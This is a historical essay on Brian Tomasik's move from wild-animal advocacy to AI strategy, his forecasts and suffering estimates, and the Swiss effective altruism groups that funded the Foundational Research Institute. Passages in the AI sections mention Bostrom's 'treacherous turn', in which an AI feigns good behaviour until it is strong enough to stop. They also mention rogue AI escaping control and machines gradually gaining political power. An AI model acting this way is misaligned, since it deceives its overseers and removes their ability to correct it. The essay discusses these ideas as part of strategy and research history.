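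Writers who are more hopeful about the future have also taken up the subject. MacAskill's *Better Futures* includes an essay on whether trade between people with different values could produce a mostly great future, with separate discussions of threats and of obstacles to trade. Threats are a particular problem for the kind of deal Tomasik wanted. If people can win concessions by dropping their opposition to a project, others have a reason to pretend to oppose it, or to threaten to create suffering unless they are given concessions too.

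Tomasik asked suffering reducers to accept other people's ambition to settle space, and colonization supporters to work on making the settlement more humane instead of more likely. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) supports part of the second request without relying on a bargain. It rejects Bostrom's rule that people who care equally about all generations should focus only on existential risk, arguing that they can also improve the long-term future in many other ways.

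## From animal advocacy to AI strategy, 2009–2015

While Tomasik was working out how to bargain with supporters of space colonization, he was also changing what he worked on. In 2009 he wanted people to care about wild animals. By mid-2014 he had left his job to study future suffering and had written a long essay about artificial intelligence. His aim was still to reduce suffering. In October 2008 he had told The Hoover Hog that virtue and rules of conduct interested him less than "getting things done", so he had no reason to stay with animal advocacy if other work would reduce suffering more.

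### Plans and donations

In the second half of 2012, Wiblin asked Tomasik which charities he recommended (*Interview with Brian Tomasik*). Tomasik named Vegan Outreach and The Humane League, which promote vegetarianism, and was donating to both. Microsoft matched its employees' donations up to $12,000 a year, and he gave enough to claim the full amount. He put more money into a donor-advised fund, which let him take the tax deduction before choosing a charity, and saved some in case he wanted to fund a project that wasn't a registered charity.

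He estimated that a dollar spent on advertisements for vegetarianism prevented about 120 days of suffering on factory farms and the deaths of 20 fish. At that rate, his $12,000 and the same amount from Microsoft would together prevent 2.9 million days of suffering, or nearly 8,000 years. But he told Wiblin that wild animals were a much bigger reason to fund such work. He planned to switch his donations to a group that campaigned specifically for wild animals once one existed, and expected to support Animal Ethics the following year.

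In December 2012 he wrote that he was helping friends create a charity for wild animals, and that in a few years he might also work on artificial minds, or on some better idea. But according to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, he began a Facebook poll on 11 July 2013 to name an organization that would research future suffering, and left Microsoft that October to focus on research. He also changed his recommendations to donors. In his essay on AI he suggested the new Foundational Research Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute.

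Tomasik continued his animal advocacy. According to his EA Forum biography, he served on the board of Animal Charity Evaluators from 2012 to 2015. In the spring of 2014, within weeks of the AI essay, he also wrote about wildlife on other planets and urged vegans to care about suffering in nature. The Reality Check (2018), a podcast, lists both animal welfare and the far future as subjects of an interview he gave in 2015. In *Interview about Ethics and Effective Altruism* (Tomasik and Nam, 2016), more than two years after he had left Microsoft, the interviewer mentioned his paper on wild animals and his decision to earn to give. Many readers evidently still knew him for his earlier work.

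### Value spreading

After promoting concern for wild animals and before studying AI, Tomasik put most of his hopes in value spreading, or trying to improve the future by changing what people, and so their successors, care about. In December 2012, he had preferred this to reducing extinction risk.

Concern for wild animals was supposed to influence future decisions. People who believe that a minnow's suffering matters even when a parasite causes it have a reason to object to stocking another planet with minnows or simulating them in detail. People who can sympathize with an insect may find it easier to sympathize with a suffering subroutine. If humans kept control of AI, these attitudes might affect what they built it to do.

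For this to work, a campaign has to change people's minds, the change has to last, people have to apply it to simulated animals as well as living ones, and they have to influence decision-makers. If each step had a 50 percent chance, the plan would succeed about 6 percent of the time. On Felicifia, Östman had already noticed that some vegans resisted the idea of helping wild animals, so concern for one group of animals doesn't automatically extend to another.

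Sympathy for animals might also backfire, because somebody who loves animals may want more forests, wildlife and virtual savannahs. Tomasik told Wiblin that advocates should therefore explain that preserving and spreading natural habitats is probably bad for the animals in them. Advertisements for vegetarianism don't include this explanation, so the charities he supported in 2012 were promoting only part of what he wanted people to believe.

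### Reasons to study AI directly

Tomasik's main statement of his new priority is the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*. He wrote it in May 2014 and added to it until January 2019, so the current version combines opinions from several years.

One reason to focus on AI was that it might lock in values for a very long time. A king's servants can rebel, but a computer in charge could reprogram its servants to want to obey, so Tomasik thought that a singleton would probably never lose power from within. Changes in public opinion are less likely to last. If a campaign's effect halved every thirty years, only an eighth of it would remain after ninety years. If an AI then permanently adopted society's values, that eighth would stop fading, but a campaign of the same size run just before the AI took on those values would have eight times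 as much influence.

Tomasik also thought almost nobody was studying AI with suffering as the main concern. Most people who worked on AI safety were trying to prevent human extinction and secure a flourishing future. He had found no detailed analysis of what people with his priorities should do, and he considered this a serious gap. He wanted to understand which futures were likely before estimating how good or bad each would be. Similarly, he wrote, medieval philosophers would have achieved more by asking whether God existed than by working out which acts glorified God most.

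### How AI might arrive

In 2005 Tomasik assumed that Ray Kurzweil, known for predicting a technological "singularity", was crazy. As a computer science student he thought AI programs were "just a bunch of hacks". He changed his mind after learning more cognitive science, because the brain also seemed to consist of simple parts that worked together. In the essay he gives a probability of about 75 percent that humans will build human-level AI within 300 years if no major disaster stops them.

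For a long time Tomasik leaned towards Yudkowsky's prediction of a "hard takeoff", in which a single AI rapidly improves itself and outpaces everyone else. In early 2014 a friend argued that limited computing power would slow this down, and Tomasik came to expect a "soft takeoff", in which many groups make gradual progress and society changes along with the technology.

The usual argument for a hard takeoff assumes that progress accelerates once AIs can design better AIs. Let *I* be an AI's intelligence at time *t*. If human engineers improve it at a constant rate *c*, then

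d*I*/d*t* = *c*,

and intelligence grows in a straight line. If the AI improves itself at a rate proportional to its intelligence, then

d*I*/d*t* = *kI*,

and growth is exponential. Tomasik replied that the constants matter. Suppose an AI starts at 100 on some scale. Engineers who add 10 points a year would keep it ahead of an AI that improved itself by 3 percent a year for about 69 years. At 30 percent a year, the self-improving AI would be ahead from the start. He also questioned the second equation, because each improvement may be harder than the last. He cited Robin Hanson's observation that computers had made engineers much more productive without speeding up progress in computer chips, since the design problems had become harder too.

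Tomasik also argued that an AI trying to take over the world by improving itself would have to outpace an economy of seven billion people, and could probably gain more by selling its services. He noted that about 15 people had spent roughly four years building Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, even though they could use tools that millions of others had developed. He thought the best counterargument was that a human-level AI that thought 10,000 times faster than a person might do the work of 10,000 engineers. But he expected that far more than 10,000 people would be working on AI by then, and that other groups would have fast machines too.

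A gradual takeoff could still end with humans losing control. Tomasik compared it to the growth of the world economy, which no one directs. Machines might first become valuable trading partners, then put people out of business, and finally acquire political power.

### The forecasts in 2026

Some of these predictions have held up well. Tomasik was mostly right about how AI would develop and mostly wrong about how soon.

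| Tomasik's expectation | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI will improve in many steps, with no single project leaving the rest far behind | Borne out so far; several companies compete closely |
| AIs will absorb text from the internet long before they read as well as people | Borne out by language models |
| Investment will multiply before AI reaches the human level | Borne out |
| AI safety will become a mainstream political issue, perhaps within 25–50 years | Overtaken; it took about ten |
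| Universities or governments are better suited than most companies to develop highly autonomous AI | Overtaken; companies lead, though he allowed that Google might |
| Powerful software tools will arrive long before competent autonomous agents (added in November 2015) | Overtaken; companies already sell agents that write software |
| Human-level AI will take perhaps 90 years, and would be surprising within 50 | Unresolved, but probably much too slow |

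Tomasik noticed the first of these errors himself. In February 2015 he wrote that public interest in AI risk had grown far sooner than he had imagined, after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out. He had also taken comfort from the fact that few companies used reinforcement learning, which he considered the existing method closest to general intelligence. That is no longer true, since AI companies now use reinforcement learning routinely.

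He warned that estimates like his 90-year forecast could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and perhaps four. A factor of four in either direction gives a range from about 2036 to 2374, counting from 2014. The early end of that range no longer looks surprising, though forecasters still disagree by decades.

Tomasik's ideas about training were also fairly close to current practice. He suggested "socializing" AIs while they were still weak, by showing them many moral judgements and having people reward good behaviour. Companies now train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, though this doesn't show that the models have adopted the values behind the ratings. Tomasik thought the biggest challenge for such methods might be the "treacherous turn", Bostrom's term for when an AI pretends to be well behaved until it is powerful enough to stop. Nobody has found a reliable way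 to rule this out.

### Would human control reduce suffering?

To compare the suffering that a "rogue" AI and one with human values might cause, Tomasik made up numbers for each source of suffering. Negative numbers mean more suffering, and the units are arbitrary. The totals in the last row are not in his essay.

| Source | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering subroutines | −20 | −30 |
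| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Projects that humans would consider crazy or extreme | −10 | – |
| Wild animals, real and simulated | – | −3.2 |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | – | −100 |
| Sadists with computing power | – | −15 |
| Unforeseen ways to enlarge the universe or create new ones | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | – | +50 |
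| **Total** | **−210** | **−228.2** |

The numbers reflect his earlier view that humans would be kinder than a rogue AI but would want more conscious simulations. He gave humans the worse figure for suffering subroutines partly because simulated people need continuous computation, whereas most paperclips need none once made.

In the current copy, Tomasik's numbers favour the rogue AI by about 18 units, but he says in a later passage that a first guess may favour the human-inspired AI. He may have changed a number without updating that passage. A small change, such as valuing the unforeseen benefits at +70 instead of +50, would put the human-inspired AI slightly ahead. A rogue AI whose goal was to minimize something would do much better than either, because Tomasik thought it might shrink the universe instead of enlarging it. Replacing −100 with his guess of +50 gives it a total of −60.

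The calculation also leaves out one of his more important worries. Suppose designers want an AI to create vast numbers of happy simulated people, but it saves computing power by leaving out details, and the simulated people go mad. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would be very unlikely to cause this. People who had full control of their AI would presumably notice the problem and fix it. The danger might be greatest between these two cases, when safety researchers can give an AI goals close to human values but can't correct it afterwards. Partial success could then be worse than complete failure, so people who want to reduce suffering can't assume that every advance in AI safety helps.

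### Choosing what to work on

Tomasik scored possible projects out of 10 for their value to suffering reducers. He gave a 10 to finding out whether controlled or uncontrolled AI would cause more suffering. He also gave a 10 to designing AIs that would cause less suffering if they escaped control, for example by making them less inclined to colonize space, though he acknowledged that anyone who could reliably prevent an AI from colonizing space could probably control it completely.

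The effects of an AI's design can also be hard to predict. An AI that wanted one paperclip on every planet might be no safer than one that wanted as many paperclips as possible. It would need few resources to make its paperclips, so it could spend the rest on studying the universe to check that it had succeeded, and those studies might include simulations of suffering minds.

Tomasik gave ordinary work on AI control a score of 4 and studying the economics and politics of a takeoff a 3. He gave only a 2 to influencing the values of the people likely to control AI, although in December 2012 he had considered better values the best hope. He thought pushing his own values was less cooperative than working on problems everyone shared, and that other basic questions about AI needed more attention. He gave a 1 to helping create a singleton, the other option he had considered in 2012.

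The low score was for trying to influence a small group, not for value spreading in general. He wrote elsewhere in the essay that opposing speciesism would matter however fast AI arrived. It might matter more in a soft takeoff, because the whole of society would then help decide how people used the technology.

Tomasik's timetable allowed five to ten years to decide whether suffering reducers should want humans to control AI. If they did, they would spend another five to ten years talking to researchers and then ten to twenty lobbying for more funding. He advised against trying to restrict AI developers in the near term, because he saw them as the allies suffering reducers needed most. The first stage should have ended by 2026, but he later put the probability that human control would lead to less expected suffering at only 52 percent. Meanwhile, others had gone ahead with talking to researchers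 and lobbying for funding.

### The case for staying with animals

Oscar Horta, a Spanish moral philosopher who had corresponded with Tomasik about wild animals in 2008, continued to work on animals and helped found Animal Ethics. Tomasik told Wiblin that the organization would research and publicize animal suffering, both in nature and caused by humans, and that its focus on nature would distinguish it from every existing animal charity.

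Advocates who kept working on animal advocacy had good reasons. Farm animals certainly exist, and few people doubt that a hen can suffer. Campaigners can also check some of their results within a few years by counting how many people eat less meat or how many companies change their practices. Someone who wrote about AI strategy in 2014 might have to wait decades to find out whether the work had helped.

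Tomasik's argument from neglect could also favour work on animals. He expected AI safety to need thousands of researchers and to attract large investment, because even selfish people and governments have a reason to keep AI under control, whereas they have none to care about a starving fish. As AI safety grows, one more person may therefore make a bigger difference by working on wild animals. Tomasik would reply that very few people in AI safety study how to prevent suffering, which is why he recommended that work over ordinary safety research.

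Controlling AI also wouldn't help animals unless the people in control cared about them. A perfectly obedient AI could run factory farms more efficiently or spread wildlife to Mars. On this view, animal advocates are already doing some of the most important work on AI, even if they never mention it.

The most serious objection to Tomasik's change of priorities is that he turned from a clear present harm to a speculative future one. He could answer that a small chance of preventing an astronomical amount of suffering is worth more than a sure chance of preventing a little. But this works only if he knows which actions help. Suppose, with invented stakes, that a dollar spent on AI has a one-in-a-billion chance of changing the amount of future suffering by a trillion days. If the change is certain to be for the better, the dollar prevents 1,000 days on average, compared with 120 for a dollar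 spent on vegetarian advertising. If it is only 52 percent likely to be for the better, the average falls to

1,000 × (0.52 − 0.48) = 40 days,

and the advertising does three times as much good. Raising the 52 percent to 60 percent would bring the average to 200 days and make AI the better choice again. This supports Tomasik's decision to put research first, but only if the research can actually settle which outcomes are better. Larger stakes would also tip the balance towards AI, and Tomasik thought they could be far larger than a trillion days.

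His own timeline strengthened the objection. If human-level AI was 90 years away, he was asking people to give less attention to animals alive in 2014 for the sake of decisions their great-grandchildren might make. In November 2015 he acknowledged that slower progress would make work on AI "somewhat less important than I had thought", though he still wanted some people to start early. Progress since then has made those decisions look much closer, but it hasn't shown whether machines can suffer or which policies would help if they can.

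*Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, a later article from the Center on Long-Term Risk, recommends that people think about AI whether they focus on suffering or hope for the best possible future. One reason it gives is that nobody can confidently rule out an AI future with large amounts of suffering. That is a good reason for some people to study AI, but to persuade someone like Horta to change course, the article would also have to show that working on AI would do more good than helping animals.

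The choice was less stark for people who worked on wild animals than for those who worked on farm animals. Even Animal Ethics could do little at first for most animals in nature, because nobody knew how to help insects or newly hatched fish on a large scale. Much of its work was research and persuasion that might help animals only decades later, and it too depended on future people being able and willing to help. Campaigns against factory farming bring more immediate benefits, but if people eat less meat and farmland returns to nature, there may be more wild animals. By Tomasik's standards, that could cause more suffering than the campaigns prevent.

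## German-speaking organizations and the first research institute, 2011–2015

In Switzerland, animal advocates and people who studied future suffering worked in the same organization, which began as the local chapter of a German humanist society. By the end of 2015 it was a foundation that campaigned for vegetarian meals, collected donations from poker players and paid for research at Tomasik's new institute.

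### A humanist chapter in Basel

The Giordano Bruno Stiftung (Giordano Bruno Foundation) is a German society. Its *Think Tank for Humanism and Enlightenment* describes the foundation's goal as a humanistic and evidence-based alternative to the traditional religions. The foundation's Swiss chapter, GBS Switzerland, was an association in Basel. Caviola, one of the chapter's founders, introduced effective altruism in a talk at the University of St. Gallen in 2012. The Effective Altruism Foundation, which later took over the chapter's work, dates its community-building in Switzerland, Germany and Austria from the same year.

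A second association, Effective Altruism Switzerland, shared the chapter's projects. It could offer donors a tax deduction slightly earlier than the chapter could, so it received some large early donations and became the formal employer of some of the staff. In 2014 the local groups held 20 talks and meetings in Basel, 11 in Bern and 9 in St. Gallen. GBS Switzerland transferred all its activities and money to the new foundation in November 2015, and Effective Altruism Switzerland dissolved on 15 December.

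Adriano Mannino was co-president of the new foundation. According to the Parmenides Foundation's *Adriano Mannino*, he co-founded and led three non-profit organizations, in human rights, animal rights and AI safety. He and Lukas Gloor had belonged to the private forum where Tomasik and other suffering reducers discussed strategy in March 2013. Jonas Vollmer wrote for the foundation's blog.

According to its charter, the foundation's purpose is to improve the lives of as many sentient beings as possible. The charter lists poverty, animal suffering, international cooperation and new technologies as areas of work. This is all compatible with classical utilitarianism. On its projects page, however, the foundation describes its aim as doing the most good "in terms of reducing suffering", which is closer to what Mannino and Gloor had discussed with Tomasik.

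The foundation's accounts show how the two associations, and from 2015 the foundation too, spent their money.

| Spending in Swiss francs | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to other organizations | 494,935 | 728,067 |
| Sentience Politics (animals) | 112,524 | 112,431 |
| Outreach (in 2014, movement building and operations) | 110,894 | 131,413 |
| Raising for Effective Giving (poker players) | 47,812 | 75,166 |
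| Research (in 2015, the Foundational Research Institute) | 29,204 | 72,261 |
| **Total** | **795,369** | **1,119,338** |

The group passed most of the money on to other charities. In 2014 donors could say which ones they wanted to support, and the board followed all their wishes. Excluding these grants, the group spent about 300,000 francs on its own projects in 2014 and 391,000 in 2015. Research grew quickly, from about 10 percent of that spending in 2014 to 18 percent in 2015, but still received less than the work on animals.

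Private supporters provided most of the money. In 2013, individual donations made up 93 percent of GBS Switzerland's income, and membership fees made up the rest. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *ANBI Information*, a later statement for Dutch donors, says that most of the foundation's funding came from people who had pledged part of their income. Such support could pay for research that a government or a large charity would probably have found too strange to fund.

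### Canteen menus and poker winnings

In 2013 the group launched Sentience Politics, a political think tank for animals. In its early campaigns, the think tank asked public canteens to offer more vegetarian and vegan meals. Giordano Bruno Stiftung's *Effective Altruism* explains that it chose this goal because farming kills around 60 billion animals a year and changing a menu takes little effort. Several members of the Swiss federal parliament supported the project.

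Swiss citizens can force a public vote by collecting signatures, and Sentience Politics used this right to put forward initiatives on sustainable food. About 60 percent of voters approved counterproposals to its initiatives in Zurich in 2017 and Lucerne in 2018, but 67 percent rejected its initiative in Basel.

Raising for Effective Giving began in July 2014 at the World Series of Poker in Las Vegas. It asked professional players to give part of their winnings to charities that achieve a lot per dollar. The Giordano Bruno Stiftung thought poker players were good candidates because they calculate expected values in their work. About 50 professionals joined within months, and Martin Jacobson, who won the world championship that year, became a donor.

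The foundation says the project cost a little over $500,000 and eventually raised over $14 million that people would not otherwise have given. More than $6 million of this went to fighting poverty, more than $3.5 million to reducing risks from new technologies and more than $3 million to helping animals. The total is an estimate, because nobody can observe what the donors would have done without the project. If half the money would have gone to the same charities anyway, each dollar spent would still have brought in about $14 in additional donations.

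### The Foundational Research Institute

In July 2013, Tomasik asked his Facebook friends to vote on a name for an institute to study future suffering. The Swiss group already had donors and an animal project by then. According to Timelines, someone registered the web address foundational-research.org on 30 August, and the oldest archived copy of the site dates from 21 April 2014.

The foundation writes that "we founded" the institute in 2013, but the foundation didn't exist until two years later, so "we" must mean its predecessors. This is compatible with Tomasik's poll if he and the Swiss group set up the institute together, which seems likely because Mannino and Gloor were already discussing strategy with him. The division of work is clearer by February 2015, when GBS Switzerland's page about Tomasik called him the institute's director and "our researcher".

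At first, the institute probably had little more than Tomasik's own time to work with. Grants and Sentience Politics accounted for about 95 percent of GBS Switzerland's spending in 2013, which left almost nothing for research. In 2014 it spent 29,204 francs on research, close to the $25,000 a year that Tomasik had once guessed would pay for one employee at a wild-animal charity.

His essays on AI and on compromise with other value systems were among the institute's first publications. GBS Switzerland said he studied how to steer new technologies, especially artificial intelligence, towards ethically safer outcomes. GBS Switzerland and the institute also ran a research blog together, Crucial Considerations, whose address dates from November 2014. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American organization concerned with risks from technology, announced its first grants for AI safety.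 One went to Kaj Sotala, whom Timelines lists as a member of the Foundational Research Institute.

By June 2016 the institute's interests were much broader than wildlife and simulations. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Our Mission* (2016), a copy of the institute's page from that month, lists ethics, consciousness, game theory, global cooperation and AI safety. The institute was looking for "effective, robust and cooperative" ways to avoid dystopian futures. The word "cooperative" reflects Tomasik's argument that suffering reducers should work with supporters of space colonization instead of fighting them.

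The institute's share of the money rose sharply in 2016. That year the foundation received 877,918 francs from donors who let its board choose the project, and 372,375 francs from donors who chose it themselves.

| Share of donations in 2016 | Board's choice | Donors' choice |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational Research Institute | 50 percent | 14 percent |
| Outreach | 32 percent | 14 percent |
| Sentience Politics | 10 percent | 36 percent |
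| Raising for Effective Giving | 8 percent | 36 percent |

The board considered how much more money each project could use, so it may partly have been correcting for what donors had already funded. It also considered donors' preferences and which projects it thought most effective. Even so, the large difference suggests that the people running the foundation were more convinced of the case for studying the far future than many of its donors were.

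### The paper on artificial intelligence

On 12 November 2015 the foundation published its second discussion paper, *Künstliche Intelligenz* ("Artificial Intelligence"), which addressed politicians and the German-speaking public (Mannino, Althaus and colleagues 2015). Mannino wrote it with David Althaus, Jonathan Erhardt and Lukas Gloor, all research associates at the foundation; Adrian Hutter, a physicist at the University of Basel; and Thomas Metzinger, the philosopher who had asked that year whether an artificial mind must suffer. An English version followed in December.

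Much of the paper covers subjects that governments might already have been discussing, such as driverless cars, medical diagnosis, unemployment and stock markets run by algorithms. It recommends that all AI systems follow four principles that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had proposed. People should be able to understand how a system works and predict what it will do, outsiders shouldn't be able to manipulate it easily, and it should be clear who is responsible for accidents.

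The chapter on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in every respect, comes closer to Tomasik's essays. The authors share his view that an AI with no concern for suffering would cause suffering wherever doing so was useful. They conclude that such an AI would threaten humanity's existence and might cause more suffering than would ever have occurred without it.

They presented extinction and suffering as two possible results of the same failure. This let them avoid the question that had divided Tomasik and Shulman, whether it is good for humanity to survive and settle space. Readers could want safer AI for either reason, however they weighed suffering against happiness. They also rejected a ban on risky research, arguing that researchers would move to countries with lower standards. Instead, they asked for international cooperation and more money for safety.

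### Machines that might suffer

The chapter on artificial consciousness is just over a page long. It uses Metzinger's four conditions for suffering, then separates the question of whether any machine could suffer from the question of which machines could.

Mannino and colleagues report "a relatively solid consensus" among experts that machines can in principle be conscious. They think the best candidates are neuromorphic computers, whose hardware has the same functional organization as a brain. They cite seven works in support, but a list of experts who agree doesn't show how many disagree. Someone with a biological view like Pearce's would deny that ordinary digital computers can be conscious.

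They acknowledge much less agreement on the second question. Their example is the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, which aimed to simulate a brain in detail. Some experts thought a pure simulation could be conscious, and others denied it. The authors conclude only that, as far as anyone knows, many sufficiently complex computers might be able to suffer, including some not built like brains.

If the simulated brain were conscious, scientists might make it depressed to study depression, then do the same to many copies. This makes Tomasik's worry about scientific simulations more concrete, because researchers already study depression in mice. Metzinger feared that researchers would treat conscious machines as second-class citizens and replaceable tools, and that the machines would feel this themselves. Since people might create enormous numbers of them, the authors warn that the worst case could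 involve an "astronomical" number of victims.

They add that people would have to become much better at recognizing and respecting sentience, because small improvements would not keep up with the growing number of conscious programs. If there are a billion such programs and people wrongly treat 2 percent of them as mere tools, there are 20 million victims. If people then halve the error rate while the number of programs grows a thousandfold, there will be 10 billion victims.

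The paper recommends that governments fund joint research by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists into which systems can suffer. It also recommends that ethics committees, like those that review animal experiments, supervise work on neuromorphic computers and simulated creatures. It says people should avoid or delay creating artificial beings that can suffer, since these might appear in large numbers and would at first have no political representation.

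The advice to delay is the most ambitious part of the paper, but the paper's summary leaves it out and calls only for ethics committees. The English summary, Effective Altruism Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence* (2015), omits it too. The advice also depends more on ethics than the paper makes clear. As Shulman had told Tomasik, conscious programs might be happy. Someone who thinks it is a great loss not to create happy beings would have to weigh that loss against the risk of suffering, which the paper doesn't do. Still, on Bostrom's figures, little would be lost by a short delay, so even a classical utilitarian could support waiting until scientists know more.

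Eight professors, most of them in computer science or related fields, endorsed the paper's "core points". Their universities included ETH Zurich, Basel and the Humboldt University in Berlin. This was much more academic support than Tomasik's essays had received. But the core points also covered topics such as road safety and unemployment, so the endorsements don't show that all eight professors were worried about machines suffering.

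The paper also reached some readers outside the movement. A German book on the digital future included an interview with Metzinger about it, titled *Fukushima der künstlichen Intelligenz* ("The Fukushima of Artificial Intelligence"). In *Should we fear* (2018), written for the European Parliament's office for science and technology, Metzinger recommended the paper as an introduction to the subject, though this wasn't independent praise because he had co-written it. He repeated the hope expressed in the paper that international cooperation could prevent a race to lower safety standards, but now called this "a highly unlikely outcome". The foundation later marked the paper as out of date.

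### Why Switzerland?

The humanist background offers part of an explanation, since people who reject religious authority may be more willing to question the idea that humans rank above other animals or that nature is good as it is. The German society supported the Great Ape Project, had given an award to Peter Singer, and brought the group into contact with academics. *Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung*, a profile of the society on a German donation website, lists Metzinger as a member.

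But the society has about 50 regional and university groups, so humanism alone can't explain why the Basel chapter took this direction. The chapter's members also opposed speciesism, the practice of giving a being's suffering less weight because of its species. The foundation later wrote that anyone who takes the rejection of speciesism seriously has to consider the enormous number of wild animals. Someone who accepts this has less reason to dismiss a simulated animal, provided it can suffer.

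The last element was a belief that preventing suffering comes first, which other writers connected with the group shared. Jonathan Leighton, who wrote for the GBS Schweiz blog in March 2015, argued that reducing human and animal suffering should be our highest ethical priority, according to his author page there. His views don't show what most members thought, and the chapter's public appeals mostly used arguments that people with ordinary values could accept, such as Singer's comparison of giving to charity with saving a drowning child.

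The most plausible explanation is that a few people held all three views and had an organization that let them act on them. Tomasik had the ideas but worked mostly alone until 2013. Mannino and his colleagues had an association that could raise money, arrange tax deductions and hire staff. No study has tested this explanation, and a few friendships may have mattered as much as the philosophical views.

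The different kinds of work later separated again. Sentience Politics became independent in 2017, and a project on wild animals merged into the Wild Animal Initiative in 2019. The institute moved to London, and in March 2020 it took the name Center on Long-Term Risk to reflect its focus on risks of astronomical suffering. It became independent in late 2021. The foundation has been in liquidation since December 2024.

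### What outsiders made of it

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about the risks of new technology, was one of the first academics outside the group to discuss Tomasik's essays in a book. In *Here Be Dragons*, he observed that people who write about the future usually assume that a universe full of human civilization is better than an empty one. He used Tomasik's warning about taking wildlife to other planets to show that this assumption isn't self-evident. He admitted that he valued wildlife and understood why settlers would be tempted to bring it.

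In June 2016 the institute recruited Häggström as an adviser. In *Advisor at the Foundational Research Institute*, Häggström (2016) wrote that he had always regarded Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute as the leader in thinking rationally about the far future, and that the new institute departed even further from mainstream thought. He neither endorsed nor rejected Tomasik's view about wildlife in space, saying the issue "needs further thought".

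His readers were less patient. One asked "is this really a thing?" and pointed out that by this reasoning, killing everyone painlessly would be ethical. The same reader thought that the joy of animals should count too. Both objections are old. The one about killing resembles R. N. Smart's argument against negative utilitarianism, and the one about joy depends on the balance of happiness and suffering in nature, which nobody knows how to measure. Another reader complained that an ethics based on feelings soon becomes a "freak show", in which people are worth no more than pigs. The reply in the comments was that people should either stop pretending to care about the suffering of other creatures or change their behaviour.

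Mike Johnson made a more technical criticism in *Why I think the Foundational Research Institute should rethink its approach* (2017). He objected to the institute's functionalism, the view that consciousness consists of what a brain does and not of what it is made of. He argued that functionalism can't define suffering precisely enough, so two researchers who disagree about whether a program is in pain may have no fact that could settle the question.

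Tomasik largely accepted that consequence, since he thought people have to decide for themselves how far to extend the word "conscious". Policies can work despite some vagueness, as when governments fight poverty without agreeing on an exact definition of it. But any estimate of how much suffering computers might contain depends on which unclear cases count as conscious.

The criticism also exposes a difference between Tomasik and the 2015 paper, in which Mannino and colleagues wanted scientists to find out which machines can suffer, as though this were a fact to be discovered. Tomasik thought that even if scientists described everything a machine does, people would still have to choose what to call suffering. An ethics committee would need to know which view was right before it could say what evidence would be enough to approve an experiment.

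In September 2016, Althaus and Gloor published the institute's article on reducing risks of astronomical suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk now uses the term "s-risks" in the article.
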